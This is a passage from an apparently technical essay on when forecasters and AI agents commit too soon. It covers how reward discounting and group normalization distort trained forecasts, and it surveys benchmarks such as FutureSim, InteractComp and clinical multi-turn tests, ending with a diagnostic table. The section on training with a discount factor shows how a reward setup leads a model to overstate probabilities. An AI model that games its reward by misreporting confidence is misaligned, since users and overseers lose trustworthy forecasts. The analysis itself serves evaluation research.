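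It is less clear that impatience is the cause. Under the formula, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 79% only if er is about 0.43. Since e can't be more than 0.7, r must be at least 0.6. But half the forecasts in the sample looked no more than 118 days ahead, so people would have to value a point today at least 1.6 times as much as a point a few months from now. If they valued it 1.1 times as much, the best report for someone who believes 70% would be at most 72%. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their figures understate the incentive, because people like to be honest and may not know how the scoring works. If so, the forecasters who do respond to the incentive would have to be even more impatient.

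Another possible explanation is that people expect too much to happen too soon. Hoga and Lehmann reply that on the 197 questions that could resolve early only as No, forecasts were on average too low, as impatience would make them. They find it implausible that a mental bias would reverse when the question does. However, a tendency to overestimate change could do so. Someone who is too quick to expect a government to fall will overestimate the chance that it falls this year and underestimate the chance that it survives. The pattern was also less clear among these 197 questions, most of which were about sports competitions.

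Comparing people's first and last forecasts doesn't distinguish impatience from an ordinary bias either. For events that happen 70% of the time, the fitted lines for the two kinds of question differ by about 8 points for first forecasts and 6 for last ones. Impatience could explain the smaller gap, since it should matter more when the answer is further away, but an ordinary bias would also shrink as evidence came in.

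An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving two groups the same questions and paying one as soon as each answer is known and the other on a fixed date. If both groups overstated early events equally, impatience would not be the reason. The derivation is a sound warning about incentives, but until someone runs this experiment, the Metaculus data are better evidence that forecasts of this kind run high than of why they do.

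Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies. A platform could increase later rewards to make up for the wait, but it would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. It could stop rewarding forecasts, which would remove the reason to work on them. It could also correct the forecasts afterward, but it would need to know the size of the distortion. They prefer the fourth remedy, which is to ask about fixed dates and hold back every score until then, though people may not care about a score that arrives in 20 years.

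### Training a forecaster with a discount factor

A designer can only guess at people's discount rate but sets the rate for a trained model. Training also includes no preference for honesty that would limit the distortion.

Suppose a model makes one forecast of an event that has a 30% chance of happening. The event either happens after 10 days, or the question closes as a No after 100 days. The model receives its score when the answer is known, and training multiplies that score by γ for each day in between, so the weight is γ^10 for a Yes and γ^100 for a No. The model does best by reporting 32% when γ is 0.999, 51% when it is 0.99, and 98% when it is 0.95. No opportunity is lost during the wait, so even if a designer chose 0.99 to represent the daily chance of losing one, the discount only teaches the model to overstate the event's probability.

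The problem arises only if the forecaster can answer early, the score arrives when the forecaster answers, and training discounts later rewards. Many designers will avoid it without noticing, because they train on past questions and score each forecast immediately. It could easily appear in a simulation that replays events day by day.

Setting γ to 1 removes the distortion, as does crediting every score at the question's scheduled close. In a replay of past events, the designer already knows the answers and can instead credit each day's score on the day of the forecast. Discounting then gives early forecasts more weight, but that weight is the same whatever the outcome, so honest forecasts remain the best policy.

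Group normalization can distort forecasts even with γ at 1. Suppose a model gives several slightly different forecasts of an event with a 30% chance, and training compares them using the Brier score. Training pushes the forecast up when the event happens, because the higher forecasts score better, and down when it doesn't. When the forecasts are near 30%, these pushes balance on average because the upward push is rarer but stronger. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both pushes equally strong. Because the event doesn't happen 70% of the time, training then keeps pushing the forecast down toward 0. Subtracting the group's average without dividing, as in RLOO, avoids this.

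### How AI agents revised their forecasts

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a replay of this kind to test language-model agents. It runs through the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. Agents can search articles published up to the current simulated day, and they answer 330 forecasting questions, such as who would become Nepal's prime minister. They can give up to five possible answers to each question, with probabilities, and revise them at any time. They also choose when to move on to the next day.

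Each day's score is 1 minus the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the truth. Assigning all the probability to the right answer earns 1, assigning it all to a wrong answer earns −1, and giving no forecast earns 0. The time-weighted score averages these daily scores over the days a question is open, then adds up the averages across questions and multiplies by 100. Agents can see when each question will resolve, so they have little reason to gamble on an early answer.

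Under this score, an honest forecaster should start on the first day, however little evidence it has. An agent that gives a single answer with stated probability s, and is right with probability a, has an expected score of 2as − s² for each day the forecast stands. An agent that is right 25% of the time gains 0.06 a day if it states 25%, but loses 0.06 a day if it states 60%. Forecasting raises an agent's expected score only if its stated confidence is less than twice its accuracy, so starting early hurts a very overconfident agent.

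Goel and colleagues found that overconfidence was common in the early-2026 models they tested. GPT-5.5 did best, and its final top answer was right on about 25% of questions. Of its wrong final answers, 27% had a stated probability of at least 50%. The open-weight models, run with standard tools, ended with scores below 0 and would have done better by making no forecasts.

Some agents treated a revisable forecast as final. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without revising those forecasts. Goel and colleagues had to add instructions to make them update. After that, DeepSeek revised almost every forecast and improved a good deal. Qwen still gave forecasts on only 37% of the questions.

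Revising helped when there was something new to learn. When GPT-5.5 received no news after the first day, 17.9% of its final top answers were right, compared with 24.8% when it could read each day's articles. Without fresh news, it also kept revising and grew more confident, which brought its score below 0. Counting revisions is therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent is still gathering evidence. Schuler and colleagues also found that people who made larger revisions had worse scores, probably because a large revision usually means that the earlier forecast was wrong.

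An early forecast may also make later ones worse. To test this, Goel and colleagues started five agents from Qwen's poor first-day forecasts. Three of the stronger agents improved by similar amounts, but none of the five brought its score back up to 0 by the end, even though the agents could see that their scores were negative. Goel and colleagues conclude that agents become anchored to bad starting forecasts. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told agents not to redo a forecast from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. Following this instruction would have left many of Qwen's mistakes in place.

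In another test, GPT-5.5 forecast each question separately on the day before its answer, without seeing any earlier forecast. It was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it revised its forecasts day by day. Part of the difference is probably because the agent in the simulation had to divide its effort among hundreds of questions. The separate forecasts were not significantly better on the score that takes confidence into account. A fairer test of anchoring would give an agent the same time and articles for each question and vary only whether it sees its old forecast.

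## Checking whether a trained agent commits too soon

A short search may be the best policy, so a trained agent should be compared with when the best policy would stop searching under the true penalty for delay, if the task is simple enough to calculate this. The agent should also be tested with all the evidence available from the start. If it fails even then, searching longer would not have helped.

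### Change the delay price

A first check is to run the agent on the same tasks at several stated delay penalties, including zero, and count each kind of evidence-gathering action it takes before committing. A well-trained agent gathers more evidence as the penalty falls. If the agent does this but still stops too early at the penalty used in training, that penalty is probably too high. If the count stays low even at zero, the agent has probably learned the wrong stopping point.

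The agent may also have misread the penalty, as Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently did when it asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. Rewording the prompt is an easy way to check this. A count that never changes can also come from an agent that always gathers too much evidence, like the one that tested every data file before running any code.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with a limit on rounds instead of a penalty. Search agents received an ambiguous query, and in each round they could search the web, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or answer. Neither searching nor asking lowered their score. On 50 of the queries, raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased GPT-5's average number of questions only from 1.1 to 1.9, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.2 to 0.8. In the main test, which allowed ten rounds, GPT-5 used 4.3 on average, even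 though the scoring didn't reward stopping early.

### Offer free evidence that settles the question

The next test removes the penalty for gathering evidence and puts decisive evidence one step away. The evaluator records whether the agent takes that step and whether its answer then improves. The paired conversations that Liu and colleagues used for training also work as a test. An agent that stops equally often in both versions of a conversation is not responding to the evidence.

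Each of the 210 queries in *InteractComp* describes a little-known target using only features it shares with something famous. One describes Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, in words that also fit baseball. GPT-5 answered 67.9% of the queries correctly when given the missing details, but 13.7% when it had to search and ask questions itself, which was the best result among 17 models.

Deng and colleagues then made agents ask a minimum number of questions before answering. On the 50-query sample, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14–20% to 40% when it asked nine or more questions on average, which is good evidence that it had been stopping too soon. GPT-4o mini did not improve, and most of Claude Sonnet 4's failures came from settling on the wrong candidate even after searching and asking questions. A low score can therefore come from stopping too soon or from asking poor questions, and forcing the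 agent to ask more helps distinguish the two.

Deng and colleagues rewrote any query that at least two of three test models could answer without asking, so agents that guessed were bound to score badly. The low scores therefore don't measure how often agents misjudge ordinary queries.

Newer models also do poorly on such tasks, but haste is only part of the reason. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. For example, "Meta's operating income" could mean the whole company's or one division's. No model, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered more than 44% correctly. Five of the models were also tested with the intended meaning supplied, and then scored between 90 and 95%.

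The models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but still gave a wrong answer. Forcing GPT-5 through four rounds of clarifying questions reduced its accuracy from 20.2% to 1.5%. The average task question had four or five plausible readings, which two or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions could separate, so the main problem was probably what the models asked or how they used the replies.

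*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on long searches with an average of 2.2 ambiguous points each. The models asked 0.07 to 0.84 questions per search and got 12 to 43% of the answers right. A prompt that warned of ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% among the ten models with usable results. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions without becoming more accurate.

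A common failure was to keep searching for information only the user had, which often produced worse results than guessing. Such an agent would look patient if the tester counted searches and questions together.

Some agents fail to ask because they can't identify what is missing. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that each lacked one fact and had them choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. The best models scored above 90% on school mathematics but at most 50% on logic and planning. When Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the fact, scores on logic hardly changed, so weak reasoning did not explain the failures there.

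Choosing a question from a list tests skill more than patience. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring premature commitment. It mixed complete and incomplete planning problems and let models answer "not sure", which was the correct answer to 41.8% of the problems. Three models from 2024 and early 2025 gave that answer between 0.7% and 4.6% of the time. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), which studies longer conversations, reports that models notice when information is missing but underestimate how much, and stop before they have enough.

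### Let contradicting evidence arrive late

In the third test, the evaluator waits until the agent has given or clearly favored an answer, then supplies evidence against it. The evaluator measures how often the agent corrects a wrong answer and how often it abandons a right one. The evaluator also runs the same tasks with all the evidence in a single message, because otherwise a failure to use the late evidence could mean that the evidence was hard to understand.

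In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average. In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth.

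That comparison doesn't prove that early attempts did the damage, because early and late attempts may come from different models and problems. A result from four of the tasks is more convincing. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message, 59.1 when they arrived one by one, and 76.6 when a final message repeated every piece. That final message gave it all the information, so something earlier in the conversation, quite possibly its own wrong answers, still lowered its score by about 14 points.

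Answering the first message was not necessarily a mistake, since the user could still correct the models and nobody had told them that more details would follow. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. A tester can investigate this by pointing out the mistaken assumption. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that models often struggle to correct themselves unaided but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

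*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,035 medical cases revealed piece by piece. The instructions told models to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. On the largest set of cases, 76.5% of GPT-5 mini's first answers were right, compared with 94.8% of its final ones. When the question was held back until the end, GPT-5 mini scored 95.0%.

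GPT-5 mini answered too early but responded to later evidence. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Because it could revise freely, its first answer was more like an early forecast than a commitment, and would be harmful only if a doctor acted on it.

The researchers also varied when the laboratory results appeared. GPT-5 mini answered immediately in 75% of cases when the results came at the second of ten turns, compared with 14% when they came at the fifth. Some of those answers were reasonable, since laboratory results can settle a diagnosis. But it also answered immediately in 45.5% of cases in specialties where diagnosis depends less on them. Giving an agent a striking but inconclusive clue is therefore a good way to test whether it commits too soon.

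Models vary widely in how often they answer too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered before seeing any patient details in 3.7% of cases, and Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, did so in 99.9%.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds, and the models had to request the evidence themselves. They obtained about 57% of the available data in the first two rounds and 26% in the last. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete, only 34% were fully right by the end.

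This apparent refusal to reconsider may partly reflect the last round's added demand for a more specific diagnosis. About half of the diagnoses that were right at first became wrong or incomplete, mostly because the models did not add the exact subtype. The benchmark also cut off cases after too many wrong requests, which gave models an incentive to stop requesting data. Models that obtained more data were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69, but stronger models may simply be better at both obtaining data and diagnosing. Requiring extra requests, as Deng and colleagues did, would show whether the missing data mattered.

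### Compare confidence with accuracy at commitment

An evaluator can ask the agent to estimate its chance of being right just before it commits, then compare these estimates with the results. An agent that reports 90% but is right 60% of the time probably stops too soon because it overestimates its accuracy. If it accurately reports 60% and still skips a quick check, the reward or the stopping rule is a more likely cause.

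GPT-5's stated confidence in *InteractComp* differed from its accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. It was right less than 14% of the time, so if it was always overconfident, its average confidence was about 82%. Forcing it to ask at least nine questions reduced the gap from about 71 points to 48 on the 50-query sample.

An agent's stated confidence may not be the confidence that guides its choices. A tester can check this by offering a reward for abstaining. An agent that says it is 60% sure should abstain when the rewards favor acting only above 75% confidence.

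Good written reasoning doesn't show that an agent searched enough. Braitsch and colleagues scored the reasoning of 17 models, and 91% of it met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, even though the models left much of the data unread.

Another useful test is to ask questions with no right answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose an option 55 to 81% of the time. A prompt encouraging caution lowered the average from about 70% to 48%.

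Handler and colleagues also included questions that still had a right answer, to check for excess caution. The cautious prompt lowered accuracy on these by only about 1 point for four of the models. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the answerable ones.

These questions test whether a model declines to answer when it should. They are a weaker test of when it would stop searching, because there was nothing to search for. Open-ended patient questions are a closer test of that. When a question lacked important details but sounded harmless, the models answered too readily 81% of the time, compared with 19% when it sounded urgent, so testing only urgent-sounding questions would miss most of the problem. The type of gap also matters. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), no model did well on all six ways of making a problem incomplete or inconsistent.

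It also helps to measure separately whether an agent notices that information is missing and whether it abstains, as *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) does. If the agent notes in its reasoning that a fact is missing but answers anyway, teaching it to spot gaps won't help much.

### Look at the worst runs

An agent can do well on average and still fail badly in some runs. The bandit agents, for example, earned more after training but sometimes abandoned the best option permanently. Running each task several times and comparing the best and worst results can reveal such failures. If the worst runs contain fewer evidence actions than the best runs of the same task, haste is a likely cause. If they contain about as many, the cause may be unlucky searches or badly used evidence.

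When Laban and colleagues ran each split instruction ten times, a model's good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average. Models did worse in conversations than with single messages mostly because of this inconsistency, and their best runs got only somewhat worse.

Repeated runs can also help identify ambiguous tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs and completed 45.4% of tasks in all three runs. If every task had been equally hard and failures had been random, it would have completed only about 19% of tasks in all three. Many of its failures therefore came from the same tasks. Clarifying the instructions beforehand raised the single-run success rate to 68.1% and the share of tasks completed in all three runs to 57.6%, so unclear instructions explain some of the failures.

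### Separate haste from indecision and excess caution

An agent that never commits too soon may still wait too long or keep changing its mind. *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (Subaharan, 2026) offers three small environments useful for telling these problems apart. In each, the agent watches a number between 0 and 1 for 100 steps and can act or hold back at each one.

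- **Drift:** The number fluctuates randomly, then begins a slow, lasting rise at an unpredictable time. A hasty agent acts on a random spike.
- **Threshold Hover:** The number jitters around a threshold for a long time before it truly crosses. An indecisive agent keeps switching between acting and holding back.
- **Decision Window:** The number rises steadily, but acting earns a reward only during a certain period. A hasty agent acts before the period begins, and an overcautious one lets it pass.

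Subaharan recorded the probability of acting at every step and counted how often it crossed 50%. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 5.35 crossings in Drift and none in the other two environments. It had no crossings there because it never became ready to act, so a count of zero isn't enough to show steady judgment. A tester should therefore report how often the agent acts as well as how often it crosses 50%.

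A second agent had the same reward, but its training included an extra term that pulled its probability of acting toward a smoothed version of the signal. It averaged 1.63 crossings in Drift, 2.3 in Threshold Hover and 1.75 in Decision Window. Since the reward was identical, the extra term must have changed the timing.

The environments are more useful than these results. Both agents saw only the current number and had no memory, so neither could add up evidence over time. Subaharan also measured the probability of acting without letting the agents act, so the figures don't show which agent chose better moments. A tester should give the agent a memory, let it act, and record how long before or after the right moment it acts.

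### Trace the behavior to training

The evaluations of existing models don't show that a reward caused early commitment, because none compared models trained with different rewards. Deng and colleagues suggest that some open-weight models may have learned to avoid uncertain responses. Li and colleagues cite earlier work linking training on human feedback to overconfidence. Braitsch and colleagues suspect that models train mostly on complete medical cases, and Handler and colleagues suspect that training contains more signs of urgency than of missing information. These guesses are reasonable, but the studies did not test them.

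The studies by Laban, Fang and Tao and their colleagues describe the behavior without linking it to a reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model on kinds of ambiguity, which raised its score for asking about the right kind from 25 to 69. This shows that training can improve a model's questions, but not why they were poor before training.

To find the cause of early commitment, evaluators can train several copies of the same starting model on the same tasks, change only the penalty for delay or the reward for a guess, and repeat the tests. If retraining is too expensive, they can compare versions saved before and after reinforcement learning. This comparison can show when the behavior appeared, as with the search agent that almost stopped answering "I don't know" after training on correctness alone, but it can't fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the training tasks.

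The table gives a likely cause and a first change to try for each symptom. Experiments support some of the changes, such as training on paired cases and rewarding accurate confidence. Training on evidence that arrives in stages has less direct support.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the reward or training | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the stated price but stops too early at the training price | The delay price exceeds the true cost of delay | Measure the cost of delay and reset the price |
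| Gathers little evidence at any price | Training used one price or contained few long searches | Vary the stated price and begin with examples of longer searches |
| Ignores free, decisive evidence | Lucky guesses earned as much as supported answers | Train on paired cases that differ in one decisive fact |
| Keeps searching when only the user knows the answer | Training offered nobody to ask, or made asking too expensive | Include users who can reply, and price questions separately from searches |
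| Gathers evidence but doesn't use it | Training rarely required the evidence to change the answer | Use tasks where the first guess is often wrong and the evidence corrects it |
| Keeps a wrong answer after contradicting evidence | Training supplied all the information at once | Reveal evidence in stages, including some that contradicts earlier evidence |
| States far more confidence than its accuracy justifies | The reward counted only right answers | Add a proper scoring rule for stated confidence |
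| Knows it is unsure but answers anyway | Wrong answers lose too little, or abstaining earns too little | Set both payoffs together with the delay price |
| Does well on average but sometimes fails badly | Training tasks were shorter than real ones | Train on full-length tasks and compare versions on their worst runs |
| Almost never commits | Errors lose too much, or abstaining paid before the agent had learned the task | Teach the task by example first, then adjust the payoffs |
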